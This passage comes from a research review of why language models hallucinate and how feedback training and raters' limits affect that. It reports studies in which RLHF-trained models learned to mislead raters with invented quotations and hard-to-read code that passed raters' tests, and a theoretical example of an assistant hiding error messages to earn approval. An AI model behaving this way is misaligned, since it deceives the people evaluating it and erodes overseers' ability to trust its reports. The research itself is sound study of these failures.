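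Adding abstentions to the pretraining text does not solve the problem, because the model learns to abstain as often as writers do rather than when it lacks the answer. If writers give a date nine times out of ten when a birthday comes up, a calibrated model will also give one nine times out of ten, including for people whose birthdays it does not know.

### Tests on small models

The theory predicts hallucination in models that have never received human feedback, and researchers have found it in such models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film facts. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the researchers raised the share of facts appearing only once from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about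 50%. It could stay below that share because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration.

The researchers then made some models miscalibrated on purpose. While fine-tuning T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. They think the model generated facts it had learned well more often and uncertain ones less often. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. So miscalibration does not reliably reduce hallucination, and its effect depends on which statements the model becomes more confident in.

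Kalai and colleagues say that Miao and Kearns's work largely corroborates the relationship. That seems fair for the relationship's direction, but Miao and Kearns found that its exact size varied a lot between models and datasets, and they used only short, structured facts. The published version of their paper also lists reviewers whose initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, so it is not a fully independent check.

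In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues studied when hallucinations begin. They trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people and tested it throughout training. The model first learned general patterns, such as which universities were common. Its performance then stalled before it began to learn facts about particular people. At the same point, it started making confident false predictions about people not in the training data.

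These errors go beyond what the theorem requires. When asked about a person absent from its training data, a calibrated model would give each possible answer a probability that matches how common that answer is, and this model did so at first. It later became overconfident about such people, apparently because the mechanism it had learned for recalling facts also responded to unfamiliar names. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, and later training could use that difference to teach it to abstain.

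### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

If calibration makes a pretrained model hallucinate, later training might reduce both calibration and hallucination. The best-known evidence is a pair of charts OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. The charts group the model's answers to multiple-choice questions by confidence and plot how often each group was right. Confidence matched accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

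GPT-4 is an old model, and choosing among four letters is quite different from composing an answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on open-ended questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers were "Paris" in some form, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from several families. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many of the models with later training were poorly calibrated, and they were usually overconfident.

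Nakkiran and colleagues tested a pretrained Mistral model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and that fine-tuned version after further training on ranked pairs of answers. The first two were better calibrated, while the third was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which penalizes misplaced confidence, but learning from preferences has no such built-in correction.

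Calibration can also depend on how a user words a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-trained chat version and found the chat version more sensitive to paraphrase. The pretrained model was well calibrated on individual wordings. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of chat models' overconfidence to the conversational format, because they assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it.

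Raters may contribute to overconfidence by rewarding answers that sound sure, but it also appears when a program does the scoring. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more but left the model overconfident. When the researchers repeatedly sampled answers from the starting model, its confidence hardly varied, so training had no better-calibrated answers to reinforce.

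Fine-tuning can also reverse the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3 models that had already gone through reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on their own correct answers. The fine-tuned models had an average calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for versions given more reinforcement learning.

None of these measurements directly shows whether a model hallucinates less. For example, a pretrained model that does not know a person's birthday spreads its probability over 365 dates. Later training could move all of that probability to "I don't know" or to 7 March. Both changes take the model away from the pretraining distribution, but the first eliminates the error, while the second makes the model repeat one false date with complete confidence. Kalai and colleagues have the first change in mind when they write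 that well-trained chat models should be poorly calibrated, but the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured looks more like the second.

### Where errors begin and why they survive

Pretraining can explain why false statements arise, since a model can produce false birthdays without any feedback from raters. It does not explain why later training fails to remove them. In a 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not done so because tests reward guessing.

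Raters' failure to catch errors can't explain why false statements appear in the first place, because the model must produce a false statement before a rater can fail to notice it. Raters' approval can then make such statements more common.

The hallucination rate that users see therefore depends on how many errors the model makes before feedback training and how many of them the training removes. Suppose one model answers 20% of birthday questions falsely before feedback training, and the training removes 60% of those errors, leaving 8%. A newer model, pretrained on more text, starts at 10%. Even if its raters are less effective and training removes only 40% of its errors, its final rate is 6%.

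This weakens an earlier objection to the evaluator-advantage explanation, that models have become more capable and yet hallucinate less. Hallucination could fall because pretraining leaves fewer gaps in models' knowledge, even while raters get worse at finding the errors that remain. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to count the same model's false answers and abstentions before and after feedback training.

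## Experiments on what raters fail to notice

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training hides errors from raters by having people judge two small models before and after the training. Reinforcement learning made the models' wrong answers more convincing but hardly improved their accuracy. Other researchers have since found serious problems in the training setup, which limit how far the result applies to ordinary chatbots.

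### Judging answers under a time limit

In the reading task, the model received a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average), a question about it, and two possible answers. It had to choose one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult algorithmic problem. Both tasks had an answer key. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers to the reading questions. The programming problems had an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a correct program had to pass every test for its problem.

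The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per answer, although most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run the code on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues paid more for correct judgments. They also hired more raters than they needed and dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

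These raters' judgments were not used in the training. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study supported this rule. Raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, and the rule agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

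| Setup | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Mistaken judgments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

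Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, and in the second it fell by 1.8 points. Raters' approval of wrong answers rose more than their overall approval, so they probably did not just become more generous.

Wen and colleagues calculated how often raters approved wrong answers using only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so their result can't be due to training simply removing the obvious errors. That may be all that made errors harder to spot in the image-description study by Pang and colleagues. The reading task used by Wen and colleagues had just two options, so on these questions both versions chose the same wrong answer and differed only in the argument they gave for it.

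The raters also tried as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading answers from both versions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

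Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. For a question about open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with apparent quotations from the passage that were full of figures on economic benefits. One rater accepted the answer because of those statistics. The untrained version was easier to catch because it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

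The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer functions, so raters had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its error was easy to find because it was in a short, clearly named function.

The models had 7 billion parameters, and neither task required them to recall facts about the world. An invented quotation from a supplied passage is a closed-domain hallucination, but a faulty program is not a hallucination. The experiment is evidence about whether training can lead models to exploit what raters fail to notice, but much weaker evidence about how often training produces false dates or titles.

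### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the model only for choosing the right answer or writing a program that passed every test. On 160 of the original 250 questions, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased far less than it had under the flawed rewards.

The control also used reinforcement learning but with a different reward, so the reward must account for much of the difference. Without this control, one could argue that any reinforcement learning makes a model more fluent, and that fluent errors are harder to catch.

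The programming result in this comparison is more convincing than the reading result, because the programming raters became both more confident and better calibrated. In the reading task, the answer-key reward ignored the quality of the argument, so the model's arguments were generally weak and many raters said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving, so raters may have approved fewer wrong answers because the model argued badly rather than more honestly.

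### A dispute over the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the code from the experiment, which they had planned to build on. Their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of reading questions, apparently because they lacked the information needed to answer. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough to settle the question, leaving the model to guess. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could only judge how good an answer sounded.

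They then corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with general preferences. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So most of the gain in accuracy came from access to the full passage, while the newer model or the new prompts were enough to stop the fall.

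Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real people with limited time cannot check long articles either. They added that shortening inputs is common in training software and that the reward did not explicitly favour deception. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper did not mention these choices and presented its training as standard.

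The critics seem right that the experiment does not show what normal feedback training does, since a developer would not usually ask a model about a story it cannot read. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or revisit the other reading setup. In the programming setup, they found a milder version of the flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short, but did not retrain the model. Their corrections also do not affect the human measurements, because the raters had the whole passage and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers.

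The flawed setup is a useful extreme case for studying hallucination. Training produces better-sounding falsehoods when the reward cannot depend on the truth and the model usually cannot know it, but more correct answers when both have the evidence. The repair gave the passage to both at once, so it does not separate the effect of poor checking from that of gaps in the model's knowledge.

### Assertive wording

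Raters miss more errors when an answer sounds assertive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to some prompts to be assertive or cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response. The researchers excluded refusals and checked a sample of responses themselves to estimate the true error rate.

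| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The assertive responses contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in them. Unlike the Bard raters, these workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. However, they earned 60 pence for each pair of responses, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for several kinds of error.

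The assertive row is fairly good evidence that people missed errors. The cautious row is harder to interpret. Cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them than in ordinary responses, yet the crowdworkers marked more. Some crowdworkers may have looked harder because the text sounded doubtful, and others may have called a response inaccurate because they disliked its tone.

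Some evidence supports the second possibility. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses written for a different request, workers also marked them as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to lower raters' judgments of accuracy.

*Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 study of how reward models score expressions of doubt, also tested how people react to confident errors. Researchers asked 25 people to name the capitals of obscure countries, choosing questions that few people could answer so that participants had little to judge by except the wording of an AI system's answer. Participants could accept the answer or look it up later, and they lost a point for accepting a wrong one. They accepted wrong answers phrased with certainty 73% of the time. In a separate test, people relied on plain statements, without phrases like "I'm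 certain", nearly as often as on emphatic ones, about 90% of the time.

### Marking down expressed doubt

Raters' dislike of doubt can distort training even when raters miss no errors. The clearest evidence is a reward model test in *Relying on the Unreliable*. The researchers gave the model questions about capital cities, paired with responses that contained only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", and named no city. The model gave low scores to phrases expressing doubt. Since the responses made no claim to check, those scores must reflect a reaction to the wording.

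Human raters show a much weaker preference. In the datasets used to train that reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful texts 9% less often than plain ones. These comparisons do not hold accuracy constant, so some doubtful texts may have lost because they were vaguer or wrong. Even a small bias in the data can matter if the reward model exaggerates it, as it apparently did here.

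Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared wrong answers that expressed uncertainty with wrong answers that did not, and every reward model tested significantly preferred the direct ones. Both answers were wrong, so a failure to spot the error cannot explain the preference. When only the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias by adjusting the models' internal representations, without giving them new facts.

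Hosking and colleagues found something similar for abstentions. They asked one group of crowdworkers to mark errors and another to give each response an overall score, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The scorers may have missed many of the factual errors, but a refusal is always visible. A model trained on such scores would therefore learn to avoid refusing before it learned to avoid making factual errors.

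### How often raters notice errors

The experiments allow rough estimates of the detection rate. For Wen and colleagues' raters, the rate is the share of wrong answers they did not approve. For the crowdworkers, the error rate they reported divided by the rate the researchers estimated is an upper limit, because some of the errors they marked may not have been errors.

| Material | Conditions | Share of false answers noticed |
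|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes, passage supplied | 59% before training, 35% after |
| Reading, reward from general preferences (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes, passage supplied | 53% before, 30% after |
| Programs (Wen and colleagues) | 10 minutes, could run the code | 70% before, 52% after |
| Image descriptions (Pang and colleagues) | Image supplied | 70% before, 60% after |
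| Summaries, product descriptions and guides (Hosking and colleagues) | Web search allowed, under 3 minutes per pair for a typical worker | At most 21% for ordinary wording, 9% for assertive, 57% for cautious |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Counting "unsure" as noticing the error makes the rates in the first three rows too high. The crowdworkers' rates may understate what one person notices, because Hosking and colleagues took the majority verdict of several people, so an error that one worker in four spotted would count as missed. The researchers who set the true rate also knew what they were testing.

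Even so, none of these groups noticed more than about 70% of errors, and the rate was lowest in the only task where people had to find the evidence themselves. In the earlier model of when guessing is worthwhile, with a penalty of 3 for a noticed error, the drop in the share of errors noticed from 59% to 35% would lower the confidence needed to answer from about 0.58 to 0.28.

None of the figures comes from the raters who train commercial chatbots, whose time limits and expertise vary widely. The figures also don't include a detection rate for AI raters. *One Bias After Another* measures how reward models react to doubt, not their detection rate.

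### What a partly informed rater teaches

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what a model learns from a rater who sees only part of what happened. In its example, an AI assistant tries to install software and fails. The assistant can leave the error message on the screen or send it somewhere the user will not look. A user who sees no error message may assume that the installation succeeded and rate the assistant highly, which teaches it to hide errors.

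The theory assumes that the rater sees an observation $o$, considers the different things $s$ that could have produced it, and gives each a probability $B(s \mid o)$. If $G(s)$ is how good each outcome really is, the rater's score is the average

$$G_{\text{obs}} = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s).$$

Standard feedback training favours whatever makes $G_{\text{obs}}$ high, which is the same as favouring good outcomes only if the rater's beliefs are accurate enough.

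The same calculation applies to a question about someone's birthday. Suppose a correct date should score 1, a wrong date −3 and "I don't know" 0. A rater who cannot look the date up, but believes that chatbots get such dates right 90% of the time, will score any plausible date at $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.6$. This is 0.4 too low for a correct date and 3.6 too high for a wrong one, which therefore scores higher than "I don't know".

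Training can exploit both the rater's overestimates and underestimates. Lang and colleagues call behaviour that increases the average overestimate deceptive inflation. An example is stating more dates the model does not know. They call behaviour overjustification if it reduces the average underestimate but makes the response worse. For example, a model that knows the date might add a paragraph of supporting detail that the user does not need. They prove that if training on such feedback settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, that behaviour must involve at least one of the two, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

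A rater does not have to check every claim to avoid this. Lang and colleagues point out that a rater who knew exactly how the model behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would give correct scores on average without seeing anything. If the rater knew that the model picks birthdays at random, the score for a date would fall to about −2.99, and "I don't know" would score higher. They consider such a rater unrealistic. Still, the result suggests that overestimating the model's general reliability can do as much harm as failing to check a particular date.

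The theory fits the software example better than it fits most hallucinations, because it assumes that the model sees everything that happened and only the rater lacks information. A model that has never learned a person's birthday lacks information too. It can still learn that stating a date scores higher than abstaining, but it cannot distinguish a true date from a false one.

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could correct for it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with the simulated robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object. If the rater approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, developers should credit holding the ball rather than hovering in front of it. Likewise, if a rater approved a false date because they believed it, developers should treat the approval as evidence that the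 rater values correct dates, not as a reward for that particular date. Finding out what raters believed is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to represent those beliefs, but have not tested this experimentally. Lang and colleagues also show that even exact knowledge of a rater's beliefs sometimes leaves it unclear what the rater values.

Lang and Forré distinguish raters who lack access to what happened from raters who have access but lack the competence to judge it. For example, a rater may read a complete mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

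## Answers raters can check against a given text, and answers they cannot

If hallucination persists because raters cannot check facts, it should persist less in tasks where the evidence is on the rater's screen. A rater can compare a summary with the article, but would have to look up an obscure politician's birthday to check an answer about it. OpenAI has published figures for both kinds of task since 2022, and they fit this explanation less well than one might expect.

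### Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines two kinds of hallucination in a footnote. Closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is told to "use only information provided in a given context" but makes up extra information, such as details in a summary that were not in the article. Open-domain hallucination occurs when a model "confidently provides false information about the world" without reference to any particular input.

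An open-domain hallucination has to be false, but on this wording a closed-domain one only has to be missing from the text. The definitions are more consistent if each sentence of a summary is treated as a claim about what the article says. "The mayor resigned on Tuesday" then means that the article reports a resignation on Tuesday. If the article gives no day, that claim is false, even if the mayor did resign on a Tuesday.

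Researchers also use the terms intrinsic and extrinsic, which divide cases differently. In work on summarisation, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article says that a firm lost $3 million, a summary that reports a $5 million loss contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that names a chief executive the article never mentions contains an extrinsic one. Both errors are closed-domain. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" more broadly, for any answer that contradicts the prompt, including a wrong count of the Ds in DEEPSEEK, where there is no source document.

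Intrinsic hallucinations are usually easier to catch. A rater needs to find only one sentence in the article to show that the loss is wrong, but has to read the whole article to be sure that it never names the chief executive.

### Some hard cases

A true or useful addition can still count as a closed-domain hallucination. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on how OpenAI built InstructGPT, includes the model's answer to a prompt asking for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The recipe gave no amounts for the beef or the ketchup, but InstructGPT listed a pound of beef and a quarter of a cup of ketchup. Those amounts may suit the dish and help a shopper. The user never told the model to use only the recipe, so it is debatable whether the amounts count as closed-domain hallucinations.

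Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark tests whether a model's answers are supported by a supplied document. Every prompt tells the model to draw only on that document, and a response fails if any informative claim lacks support there, even if the claim is true (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*).

Wrong inferences are another difficult case. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, the pretrained model behind InstructGPT, an obituary of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and asked who announced her death. The obituary said that the Supreme Court did, but GPT-3 answered "Chief Justice John Roberts", whom the obituary also quoted. This is a closed-domain error because the obituary doesn't support the claim that Roberts made the announcement. Any careful reader could catch it, but a faulty inference from a contract or a clinical study might take a specialist to notice, even with the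 document open. FACTS Grounding largely leaves such cases out, because its designers avoided prompts that require expert knowledge or logical reasoning.

Misread search results fall between the two categories. Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday, and the model finds a page that gives 12 May but reports 21 May. The user supplied no text, so the answer looks like an open-domain hallucination, but the page the model found had the right date. If the page is wrong and the model copies it correctly, the answer is false but faithful to its source. In either case, the rater's chance of catching the error depends on seeing the page and having some reason to doubt it.

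### What the raters' limits explanation predicts

If raters' inability to check facts is the main cause of hallucination, feedback training should reduce closed-domain errors far more than open-domain ones. The earlier model of when guessing raises the expected reward shows how large the difference could be. With a penalty of 3 for a noticed error and a rater who notices 90% of false statements, the language model should make a claim only if it is more than 72% sure of it. If the rater notices 20%, it should make the claim however unsure it is.

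A document only helps a rater who has time to read it and reads it carefully. Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage and still approved many wrong answers. FACTS Grounding uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, and the longest would take more than an hour and a half to read at the pace Wen and colleagues assumed. The prediction therefore applies most clearly to short texts and to raters who lack knowledge rather than time.

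### InstructGPT's results

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. They wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt to train the reward model. To test the models, the contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, and marked whether each contained a hallucination. On closed-domain tasks such as summarisation, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

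That halving combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues plot the supervised model separately, and OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the numbers. The table sets them beside results from two automatic tests in the paper. SQuADv2 contains questions about a supplied passage, while TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions and supplies no passage.

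| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning added | Reinforcement learning plus pretraining text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination, all model sizes (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | — | 17.2% |
| SQuADv2 score, largest model | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| True and informative answers on TruthfulQA, largest model | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

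The supervised model hallucinated least. InstructGPT's rate was more than twice as high by either of OpenAI's figures, 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper. OpenAI does not explain why the two figures differ. In Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works*, the researcher Nathan Lambert also concludes that the reinforcement learning step increased hallucination.

These results are close to the opposite of the prediction. Raters' rankings enter the training only in the reinforcement learning step, during which hallucination seems to have risen on tasks where raters had the source. The same step greatly improved results on TruthfulQA, where raters had no source. However, TruthfulQA is not a good test of obscure facts. One of its questions is whether coughing can stop a heart attack, which many raters would know or could quickly look up.

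The most likely explanation is that OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness during training. It reversed the order for the final evaluation. The shopping list shows how this could increase hallucination. The contractor who wrote the example answer for that prompt listed the ingredients without amounts, so a model that imitated such answers would have little to invent. A list with amounts looks more helpful, and a rater who noticed that the amounts had been added might still have ranked it first. In the model of guessing, this corresponds to a low penalty for errors rather than a low detection rate.

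InstructGPT's hedging suggests that the instructions given to raters do affect how the model answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged too much partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility".

Carelessness probably contributed too. One contractor wrote an example summary of a passage which said that weekly jobless claims had risen from 866,000 to 870,000, but gave the first figure as 860,000. The error is small, but it shows that a person can misreport a short text in front of them. Lack of expertise is a less likely cause, because OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip prompts they were not qualified to judge.

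However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. OpenAI trained the supervised model in the chart for 16 passes over the example answers, but trained the starting model for reinforcement learning for only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. It then kept adding pretraining text during reinforcement learning to prevent the model from losing other skills. The added text may account for some of the increase, since pretraining itself gives rise to false statements.

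TruthfulQA offers some support for that possibility. In one version of the test, which instructed models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the largest supervised model avoided falsehoods in 85% of its answers. Reinforcement learning alone raised the figure to 94%, but reinforcement learning with added pretraining text lowered it to 61%.

The SQuADv2 results point the other way. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score by 14 points, and adding pretraining text reversed the drop. The score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, so a wordy but correct reply also loses points. Overall, InstructGPT provides fairly good evidence that feedback training does not reduce hallucination merely because a source is available, and weaker evidence that the raters' rankings increased it.

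Closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation, questions about a supplied text and extraction, also made up less than 9% of the prompts that raters ranked. The reward model may have had too few examples to learn to penalise unsupported additions.

### GPT-4's results

GPT-4's figures fit the prediction better. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI measured closed-domain hallucinations with human raters and with GPT-4 itself as a classifier. To measure open-domain hallucinations, it collected real answers flagged as false and compared the models' answers with corrected versions.

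The difference between the 29-point and 19-point gains is weak evidence about raters. GPT-4 was a more capable model with different pretraining, so feedback may not have caused either gain. OpenAI also didn't report GPT-3.5's hallucination rates, so we can't tell which type of error fell by a larger share. If GPT-3.5 had hallucinated in 60% of the closed-domain tests and 25% of the open-domain ones, GPT-4 would have made about half as many closed-domain errors and about a quarter as many open-domain ones.

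### Newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025 on answering from supplied documents and on recalling facts. The recall test, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 short questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and the models had to answer without searching. The table shows three pairs of successive models. The accuracy figures count abstentions as failures, but the last column excludes them.

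| Model | Accurate with a supplied document | Accurate from memory | Wrong from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 22% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% | 33.2% | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 55% |

Recall and performance on given documents do not improve together, and the correlation between the two scores across all 15 models is only about 0.33. Gemini 3 Pro recalled much more than its predecessor but scored slightly lower on documents. GPT-5 scored far higher than o3 on documents, but its recall hardly changed. Recall has continued to improve slightly. Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in 2026, reached 78.9%.

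Eleven of the 15 models did better with documents than from memory, but the difference depends heavily on how Google built the tests. For the recall test, Google kept only questions that five other models had all answered wrongly, which lowers the recall scores. The document test requires long answers and fails any that contain a single unsupported claim. It also fails answers that are too vague to be useful, such as a statement that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell. A low document score can therefore reflect vague answers as well as hallucination.

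The document test also shows how well AI raters check a given text. Cheng and colleagues compared their two AI judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught about 49% of the responses that people had judged unsupported and wrongly rejected about 17% of those that people had accepted. For GPT-5, the figures were about 68% and 27%. Approving every response would have matched the human ratings more often than either judge did, but would have caught no errors.

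These detection rates are not much better than those of Wen and colleagues' hurried human raters. They also make small differences between models, such as Gemini 3 Pro's five-point drop, hard to interpret. A developer who used such a judge for training would reward many unsupported claims, even though the judge had the document.

### Separating the rater's evidence from the model's

Even a large, consistent advantage for closed-domain tasks would not show that raters' checking caused it. The pretraining explanation predicts the same advantage, because a model given a document does not have to recall the facts.

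A better experiment would train four versions of a model on questions that a document answers, giving the document to the model, the rater, both or neither. If false answers come mainly from raters' inability to check facts, giving the document only to the rater should greatly reduce them. The model still could not look up the facts, but it would learn to abstain if training penalized errors more than abstentions. If gaps in the model's knowledge matter most, giving the model the document should help even when the rater does not have it.

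Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the reading experiment roughly covers two of these conditions, the one where both have the document and the one where neither does. Testing the other two would show how much of the gain in accuracy came from better checking. InstructGPT's results suggest that this share would also depend on whether raters were told to put truth before helpfulness.

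## Giving raters search results and evidence

If raters approve false answers because checking takes too long, giving them the evidence should reduce hallucination. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind built three systems that showed raters the sources for each answer. Other researchers later replaced the human rater with a program that looks up the evidence.

### What the raters saw

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links and save passages as references, then use those passages to write a paragraph-length answer. Most questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers trained the model on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, then collected about 21,500 comparisons, each between two answers.

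Each comparison took about ten minutes. The contractors, who usually had a degree, had passed a paid trial and worked from a 17-page manual. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and chose the better answer overall. But for most of the project, nine comparisons in ten required only the final choice, and training used only that choice. Under the manual, contractors were to consider unsupported information before anything else, whereas InstructGPT's raters had put helpfulness first.

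OpenAI did not ask the contractors to research claims independently, because it thought this would be difficult and subjective. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Even with the references, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), gave raters less to check. The system sent each question to Google, read the results, and gave an answer with a single quotation. The software allowed only exact quotations, so raters did not have to check whether the model had invented one. They judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". The researchers took training data only from raters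 whose preferences matched their own in at least 85% of test cases.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to conversations with Sparrow, another DeepMind model. Sparrow itself determined whether to search. Raters chose between four possible replies, two of which came with a passage of up to about 500 characters from a web page. For each of those two, they also said whether the reply was plausible and whether the passage supported it.

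### Separating the evidence from the search

All three systems gave the rater evidence and let the model search, so comparing them with an ordinary chatbot cannot show what the raters' evidence contributed. Comparing versions that could all search is more useful.

The table shows how often raters judged answers both plausible and supported. The first column is for models trained only to imitate answers raters had approved. The last column adds a selection step, in which the system writes several answers and shows the one the reward model scores highest.

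| System and questions | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, short factual questions | 50% | 61% | 80% (best of 64, no reinforcement learning) |
| GopherCite, requests for explanations | 36% | 46% | 67% (best of 16, with reinforcement learning) |
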